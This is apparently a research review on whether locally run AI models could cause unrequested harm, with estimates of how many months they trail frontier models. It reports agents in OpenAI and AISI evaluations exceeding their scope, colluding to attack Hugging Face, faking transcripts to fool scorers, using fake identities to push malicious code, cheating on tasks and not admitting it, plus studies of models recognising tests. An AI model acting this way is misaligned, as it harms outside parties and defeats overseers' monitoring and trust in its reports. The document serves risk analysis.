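*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Anyone who runs a model at home and leaves it reachable from the internet without protection could end up supplying the computing power for such attacks.

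None of these sources documents a confirmed attack in which a criminal ran the model on a home computer. Closed models would make up most of the reported cases even if criminals used closed and downloadable models equally, because Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own logs for misuse and publish what they find. Evidence that a criminal used a local model usually has to come from a seized computer, captured malware or a careless forum post.

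## Harmful actions nobody asked for, and how they change with capability

The agents in the self-copying and worm tests attacked other machines because researchers told them to. In July 2026, agents running on frontier models attacked outsiders in two separate evaluations without being told to. Whether a local model could do something similar depends on both its capabilities and its tendencies.

### Counting attempts as well as successes

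The share of runs that end in unrequested harm is

harmful runs = attempt rate × success rate per attempt

Suppose a weak agent tries a forbidden shortcut in 20% of its runs, but only 5% of those attempts succeed. It does harm in 1% of its runs, so its owner may well think it is safe. A stronger agent tries the shortcut in only 10% of its runs but succeeds 60% of the time, so it does harm in 6%. The weak agent looks safer only because most of its attempts fail. If its owner downloads a new version that still tries the shortcut in 20% of runs but succeeds 60% of the time, the rate of harm rises from 1% to 12%.

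To measure a model's propensity, testers therefore have to count attempts, including clumsy ones. Even the attempt rate depends partly on capability, because an agent cannot take a route it has not noticed. Testers can address this by using a honeypot, a test that leaves a forbidden route in plain view, or by looking for a harm well within the model's abilities. Souly, Kirk and colleagues took the second approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do the work.

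### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

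OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal server. One agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the server and that it could create folders there, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Other agents replied in the same way. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

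Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. Their reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. But hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, and most of the agents that joined were looking for information about how the scorer worked.

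On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated files. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

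About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. METR thinks these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One carried on anyway, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

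Only a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack, but most of the others never used the message board, so they may never have faced the choice. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The second figure comes closer to measuring propensity to join, although these agents had already spent hours on the board with others that were trying to cheat.

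METR's team had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. The model made mistakes, and its readings often favored the agents. The number of agents involved is therefore more reliable than the account of their motives.

### AISI's 122 runs

Less than two weeks later, AISI had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

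In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

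The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. If the runs had been independent, a gap that large would probably not be due to chance. But one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so a single bad run may have led to several more. The other five models had no incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 10% of its runs would still have about a 40% chance of completing nine without an incident.

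AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed open internet access, and it had no live monitoring of the runs. The agents' instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that no legitimate solution existed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI does not know how far the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

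Most of these conditions are normal for a local agent with a web browser, which runs without a provider's classifier and which nobody monitors. But the tasks were very unusual. In both incidents, testers had told the agents to break into something, and the agents then attacked the wrong target. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave when asked to sort someone's email.

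### Astra and Sol

AISI later tested for this behaviour in a simulation, where no real person could be harmed. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September 2026, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The software security company Socket reports in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the safety report OpenAI published with Astra also describes independent tests of this kind, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

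OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. After the Hugging Face attack, the company gave both models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

Two models are not enough to establish a trend in either direction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, found that Astra was better at hacking than Sol and discovered previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. But the models' training also differed, so a change in behaviour could come from greater capability, different training or both.

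A model may also complete more attacks because it is more skilled, rather than more inclined to attack. If a test counts only completed attacks, a more skilled model will score higher even if it makes no more attempts.

### Which of these abilities local models lack

The two July incidents relied on agents persisting for a long time, coordinating with each other and being able to find a way into other people's systems. Local models have been tested on only parts of this.

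| Ability | Frontier agents in July 2026 | Local models in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Some worked toward one goal for days | Gemma 4 26B completed no plan of up to ten steps in AgentFloor |
| Coordination | Hundreds found one another and divided up the work | Qwen3.6-27B handed work to a second agent when told to |
| Finding flaws | Found a way into a company's live servers | Qwen3.6-27B broke into a server with an easy planted flaw; an 8-billion-parameter model managed only the most obvious flaws |

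Only the ability in the first row is clearly missing, and a harness can partly make up for it. The worm in the previous section kept spreading for a week on a compressed open-weight model. None of the tests checked whether small models have the other two abilities, cooperating without instructions and finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system. The Hugging Face attack also depended on thousands of agents sharing one server, while a home computer usually runs only a few.

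Smaller harms require none of this. An agent can delete someone's backups to free up disk space, or change a failing software test so that it passes, in a single tool call. Weak agents may have more occasions to cause such harm, because they find more tasks impossible. In both incidents, tasks that were impossible or appeared so seem to have encouraged agents to look for forbidden workarounds. A persistent weak agent might do the same, but one that gives up early, as small models often did in AgentFloor, would not.

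### Cheating and owning up to it

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the person who set the task did not intend. AISI measured a form of it in hacking exercises with clear rules, counting any attempt to reach the goal through a prohibited or out-of-scope action. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results for five models, none of which was told to cheat.

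| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three points either way. With similar margins for the others, OpenAI's three models are too close together to rank, and so are Anthropic's two. There is no sign that a company's newer models cheat more, or much less, than its older ones. The companies do not publish parameter counts, so the results cannot show whether cheating depends on model size.

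When testers questioned them afterward, many of the models often did not admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI adds that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The institute does not treat every case as intentional deception, but a user who relies on the agent's report would be misled either way.

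Longer tasks may give agents more opportunity to cheat. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. It also reports deception in about 25 of 44 incidents of misbehaviour. METR looked only at cases where something had already gone wrong, so the second figure is not a rate for ordinary use.

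The first figure could matter for local models. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on high-scoring records of a larger model's work. If a scorer cannot detect cheating, some of the highest-scoring records may contain it, and a small model trained on them could learn to cheat as well as learn the skill. This is plausible, but none of these tests examined it. They covered only frontier models and did not compare reward hacking or deception between small and large models of the same family.

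### Do larger models recognise tests more easily?

A test of propensity is only useful if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could change that behaviour. One study claims that this ability grows predictably with model size.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in the models' internal calculations. They fed each model 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and recorded the numbers each layer produced. They used the average difference in these numbers between the two kinds of prompt as a "linear probe", which scores how test-like the model's internal state is for any new prompt. They then applied the probes to 400 other prompts.

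Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other kind. A value of 0.5 means the probe is guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. They compared the best layer of each model, with sizes from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported a power law, which has the form

|AUROC − 0.5| = a × N<sup>b</sup>

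where N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants.

The evidence for this law is thin. The paper gives no values for a and b and no measure of how well the curve fits. The law also cannot hold indefinitely, because the left side cannot exceed 0.5. Most seriously, Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected Qwen's training data contained benchmark material. The abstract mentions 15 models, but the paper lists only ten outside the Qwen family.

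Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back to the analysis. He applied similar probes to 11 models and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. The table shows the two families in which he tested at least three sizes.

| Model | Probe (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
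| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

As the models get larger, the probe's accuracy fluctuates without a clear trend in the Qwen family and drops in the Gemma family. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

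His results rule out a law that applies to every family, but he did not retest the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models behind the original trend. He also says the earlier study typically covered only one or two sizes per family. That is true of most of its families, but it tested Gemma 3 at five sizes.

Neither study shows that a model acts on what it recognises. Among the Qwen models, the probe worked best on the 3-billion-parameter version, yet that model did no better than chance when asked. A probe may detect the style of exam questions even if the model doesn't use that information. Neither study tested whether models behave better once they recognise a test, which is what matters for safety.

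Evidence from frontier models is just as mixed. The website Nexairi Mentis, summarising the study by Souly and colleagues, reports that the pre-release Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it was being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI likewise measures what it calls metagaming, or reasoning about how a response will be graded or monitored, only when Astra writes that reasoning down.

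### More effective, rarer or harder to detect

People who expect capability to make unrequested harm worse usually argue that a better agent carries out its bad plans more effectively. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since a less capable agent could not have used a stray password to take control of a company's servers. AISI's finding about Astra is also consistent with it, as are the tests in which models were instructed to hack, where a newer Qwen model did much better than an older one of the same size.

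Others expect better training to make such behaviour rarer. OpenAI's tests support this, but the size of the improvement varies widely between tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the company's figures. In a honeypot version of ExploitGym, misbehaviour fell from 55.4% with Sol to 0% with Astra. Compliance with harmful instructions from other agents on a message board fell from 52% to 0%. In realistic work settings, the improvement was only two- to threefold. In simulated coding work, the most serious of three grades of misbehaviour was about half as common with Astra, but the two milder grades were almost as common as before.

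The post concludes that OpenAI fixed the specific failures that had embarrassed it and left the underlying tendency in place. This may be right, and it fits AISI's finding that Astra attacked more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. But the post goes too far in saying that the pattern is hard to explain in any other way. Astra might have recognised tests that resembled a famous incident, or the realistic settings might include borderline cases that no training would remove. In any case, harm also depends on how often attempts succeed, so if training halves the number of attempts but the success rate triples, harm rises by 50%.

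Misbehaviour may also become harder to detect as models become more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such fakes. But the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents reasoned mostly about fooling the automatic scorer and rarely considered hiding anything from people. OpenAI says that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. None of this establishes a trend, because researchers can count only the cases they detect, and a more capable model might leave fewer that they can detect.

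Detection also depends on who is watching. AISI discovered its incident because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Few people who run an agent at home would notice such traffic.

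## How many months local models trail the best models

The agents in the July incidents ran on frontier models. How soon a home computer could run an agent of similar ability depends partly on how far local models lag behind those models. For models that fit on a good gaming card, most calculations with 2026 data give a lag of five to fifteen months. Much larger open-weight models trail by about three to ten months, depending on the test.

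### How to compute a lag

To compute a lag, one takes a local model's score on a test, finds the first frontier model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the release dates:

lag = release date of the local model − release date of the first frontier model with at least that score

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of test scores that can be used to estimate how far local models trail the best ones. One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025. The first frontier model in the table to reach that level was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75% in December 2024, so the lag was about seven months.

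The result depends on when frontier models happened to come out. Before o1, the best score in the table was 62%, so the method matches o1 to every local model that scored between 63% and 75%. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus scored only 69%, but it came out in April 2025, so its lag is less than five months, shorter than that of EXAONE, the better model. Epoch smooths out such jumps by fitting one straight line to the best local scores over time and another to the best frontier scores, then averaging the distance between them.

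The lag also looks only at the past, because it compares a new local model with earlier frontier models. EXAONE matched the frontier of the previous December, but this does not show how long local models would need to match the frontier of July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 87%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates these two questions and notes that only the first can be answered on the day a model comes out. Local models took about nine months to match Grok 4, if the 87.8% that Qwen reports for Qwen3.6-27B is accurate.

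### Epoch's estimate for one gaming card

Epoch concludes that models running on a single top gaming card match the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test), 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis index and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Local models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80. By the end of July 2025, the best local model was at a level that frontier models had first passed less than eight months earlier.

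Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the benchmarks suggest. The tests also consist mainly of exam questions and chats, and small models look better on those than on long tasks.

The estimate also assumes favourable conditions. Epoch calculates that a 32 GB card can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits, but with a context of only 8,000 tokens, which an agent fills quickly. Newer models with compact caches, such as Muse Glimmer, have reduced this problem.

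Epoch's table ends in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new.

### Local models released in 2026

The same method works for more recent models. The table below includes EXAONE for comparison.

| Local model | Test | First frontier model found at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | GPQA Diamond | o1 (December 2024) | 7 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (April 2026) | GPQA Diamond | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 13 months |
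| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (April 2026) | Epoch Capabilities Index | o3 (April 2025) | 12 months |
| Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | Epoch Capabilities Index | o1 (December 2024) | 15 months |
| Qwen3.6-27B (April 2026) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | at least 5 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | about 5 months |

The 13-month lag on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence. Both models scored 84%, but Epoch tested Gemini, while the Qwen score comes from Doubleword, which sells access to models and appears to be quoting Artificial Analysis. Alibaba reports 86% for the same Qwen model. No frontier model in Epoch's table reached 86% before Grok 4 in July 2025, so using Alibaba's figure shortens the lag to nine months, even though a two-point difference could easily be chance.

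The science questions in GPQA Diamond can also hide a lag, because the test is nearly saturated and the best models all score close to the maximum. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

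The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a single test matters less. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 145.0, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.1 to 148.1. The low end of that range implies a lag of 16 months, and the high end 8 months. As a rough check, the best frontier model at the time was 13.5 points ahead, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, which makes the gap nearly 12 months. Epoch's index has no score for Qwen3.6-27B, which did slightly better than the 35-billion-parameter version on the Artificial Analysis index, so the best local model of April 2026 may have trailed by a little less than a year.

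On agent tasks, the lag looks shorter. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.6-27B scores 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Opus 4.5 is the only frontier model in Alibaba's comparison, and an earlier one may have reached this score first. Qwen3.6-27B trails Opus 4.5 on NL2Repo and on the three versions of SWE-bench that Alibaba lists.

Palisade's self-copying test, which Alibaba did not run, gives an even shorter lag of less than three months, because Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to beat Qwen3.6-27B on it. But Claude improved so much between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that this shows little beyond the local model doing better than Opus 4.5 on this one task.

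The newest figure is for Qwen3.8-27B. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that it scored only one point below GLM-5.2. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated in June from the same index that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. If Qwen3.8-27B also matches GPT-5.4, it trails by a little over five months. This is a rough estimate, because the two comparisons may use different versions of the index and an earlier frontier model may already have reached the slightly lower score. Either the lag shrank a good deal between April and August, or Alibaba got better at the kinds of tests the index contains, or both.

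All these models need a large gaming card or a laptop with plenty of memory. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models for ordinary consumer devices on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.6% of the tasks on the first attempt. Artificial Analysis reports 60.7% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the same benchmark. Someone with an ordinary laptop is therefore much further behind the frontier than the table suggests.

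### The shorter lag of large open-weight models

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January. The average had been three months from 2023 to October 2025.

Their rule is lenient. An open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the frontier model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months. The six-month figure fits the 8-point gap better, since the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points.

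Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* measured the first effect with 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on.

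Other causes could explain part of that difference. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some closed-model developers also had access to material from supposedly private tests, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

One of the private measures is METR's time horizon. A reader's comment under the analysis cites METR's finding that Kimi K2, an open-weight model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 58 minutes. This put it on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months earlier, in February 2025.

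A single model's lag depends heavily on the test. One example is GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and which AISI also evaluated.

| Measure | Source | Comparable frontier model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Overall capability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
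| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 months |
| Long simulated attack | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | nearly 7 months |

Z.ai itself places GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so on that test it trails by at least four months.

Models that fit on a home computer are further behind because they also trail the large open-weight models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which can run on a gaming card, arrived five to nine months after large open-weight models reached a similar score on Epoch's index. Qwen3-235B scored almost as high in July 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher in November.

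### AISI's results on hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak cipher. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

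Both models did worse in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and ended up level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not even the best hacking model of its time.

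Small models also fall behind most on long tasks. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so their gap to the frontier may be slightly smaller than measured.

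Two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so its lag does not show how quickly open-weight models will repeat them.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading US models.

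| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |

ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best US models achieved it for 20 on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

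Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The two agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The agencies switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison reflects what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them.

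On Epoch's general index, Kimi K3 trails the best models by only about four months. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the model does so much worse at hacking. US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this explanation is right, open-weight models may take longer to acquire the abilities that companies withhold from customers. But the accusation alone does not establish that distillation caused the gap. A simpler possible explanation is that general tests are too easy to separate the best models, while ExploitBench is still hard enough.

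No home computer could run Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 GB of memory at 4 bits each.

### Does laptop AI double every 10.7 months?

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* measures progress without reference to the frontier. Every few months, it picks the best open-weight model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook and generates at least five tokens per second. The chosen model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 (Llama 3 70B) to 47 in May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash). The article concludes that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law:

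doubling time = 24 months × ln(2) / ln(47 / 10) ≈ 10.7 months

The arithmetic is correct, but doubling only makes sense for a quantity with a true zero. Transistor counts have one, but a score of zero on the index means only that a model failed those particular tests. If Artificial Analysis added easy questions that gave every model 20 extra points, the scores would rise from 30 to 67 instead of from 10 to 47, and the doubling time would be 21 months, even though the models had not changed.

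Artificial Analysis revises its index. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 43 on version 4.0 and, according to Doubleword, 18.2 on version 4.3. Epoch's index uses yet another zero point. Llama 3 70B scores 122.6 on it, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released two years later, scores 145.0. By the same formula, intelligence would take more than eight years to double on Epoch's scale.

The points between the first and last dates are also questionable. The series drops from 16 in October 2024 to 14 in March 2025, which breaks the article's rule, since the model that scored 16 still fitted on the laptop. The series then jumps to 33 with gpt-oss-120B. The article attributes this jump to mixture-of-experts designs, but it leaves out QwQ-32B, a dense reasoning model that came out in March 2025 and would have fitted easily. On an older version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48, about the same as the smaller gpt-oss model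 released five months later. Training models to reason probably explains much of the jump.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) also expresses progress as a ratio. It compared local models with the much larger Qwen3-235B on ordinary chat requests. The best local model did at least as well on 28.0% of requests in April 2024 and on 78.2% in August 2025, which the paper calls a 2.8-fold improvement in 16 months. The share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot double again.

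Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem because it depends only on which model scored higher, so stretching the scale does not change it. But the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when the frontier moves faster. On Epoch's index, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year with models that did not write out their reasoning, and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived. A local model that trails by 12 months is therefore more than twice as many points behind as it would have been at the earlier pace.

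## When local models may reach the capabilities that raise the risk

If local models keep trailing frontier models by the same number of months, one can forecast when they will gain an ability by adding that lag to the date a frontier model first had it. By this method, a model that runs on a good gaming card should match Claude Mythos Preview, the first model with a measured time horizon of at least 16 hours, between early 2027 and early 2028. The dates are less certain for everyday work. For hacking, they may matter less than they seem to, because criminals can already rent servers that run larger open-weight models.

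### Three thresholds to watch for

"More capable" is too vague to forecast. The table lists three abilities that would each raise a particular risk, and that testers could check.

| Threshold | Main risk | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably passing 80% of AgentFloor's branching tasks and repairing most errors | Mistakes and hijacking | No model reliably passed 60% |
| 80% success on tasks that take a person eight hours | Unrequested harm while nobody is watching | No measured horizon for any current local model |
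| Completing a long attack on a defended network without human help | Deliberate misuse | No published result with active defenders |

Reliable branching raises the risk because people give a more dependable agent wider permissions. Local models will probably gain this ability before the others, since training on branching exercises has already helped an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 passed only about half of AgentFloor's branching tasks, and the lag method can't be used to estimate when local models will branch reliably without a known date on which frontier models reached 80%.

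Public results also give no basis for estimating when a local model could successfully attack a defended network. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on AISI's undefended network, and the model is about 90 times too large for a gaming card.

### What a constant lag implies

Recent readings of METR's data show frontier time horizons doubling about every four months. If they double every T months and local models trail by L months, then

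local horizon / frontier horizon = 2<sup>−L/T</sup>

With T = 4, a 12-month lag is three doublings, so local models have an eighth of the frontier's horizon. The table also uses two doubling times from METR's January 2026 re-estimate: 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The lags of 6 and 12 months are the ends of Epoch AI's range for a single gaming card. The 22-month lag is a pessimistic case from the top of an older Epoch range for open-weight models of any size.

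| Lag | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 12 months | 1/17 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 22 months | 1/184 | 1/45 | 1/11 |

Faster progress at the frontier widens the capability gap, but it does not change when local models match a model that already exists. METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. Local models would match it in September 2026 if they lag by 6 months, in March 2027 if they lag by 12, and in January 2028 if they lag by 22.

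September 2026 has passed, and nothing suggests that a local model reached that level. Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest candidate, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, and Opus 4.6 has a shorter horizon than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 is almost 30 times as large as the Qwen model, yet it got only about as far as Opus 4.5 in AISI's long simulated attack.

A lag of more than a year seems more realistic for agent work. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that the open-weight model performed comparably to the best models from seven months earlier. On a separate set of AI research tasks, R1 was only comparable to GPT-4o, which was eight months older. Later that year, Kimi K2 trailed the best models by more than eight months. Models that fit on a gaming card trail large open-weight models by a further five to nine months on Epoch's general index. Adding the two lags gives 12 to 17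 months, so models on gaming cards would match Mythos Preview between March and August 2027. The date could be later, because small models do worse on long tasks than on general tests.

Nobody can check such a forecast precisely, because METR's measurements become unreliable at this level. METR warns against trusting values above 16 hours from its current tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by submitting hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests.

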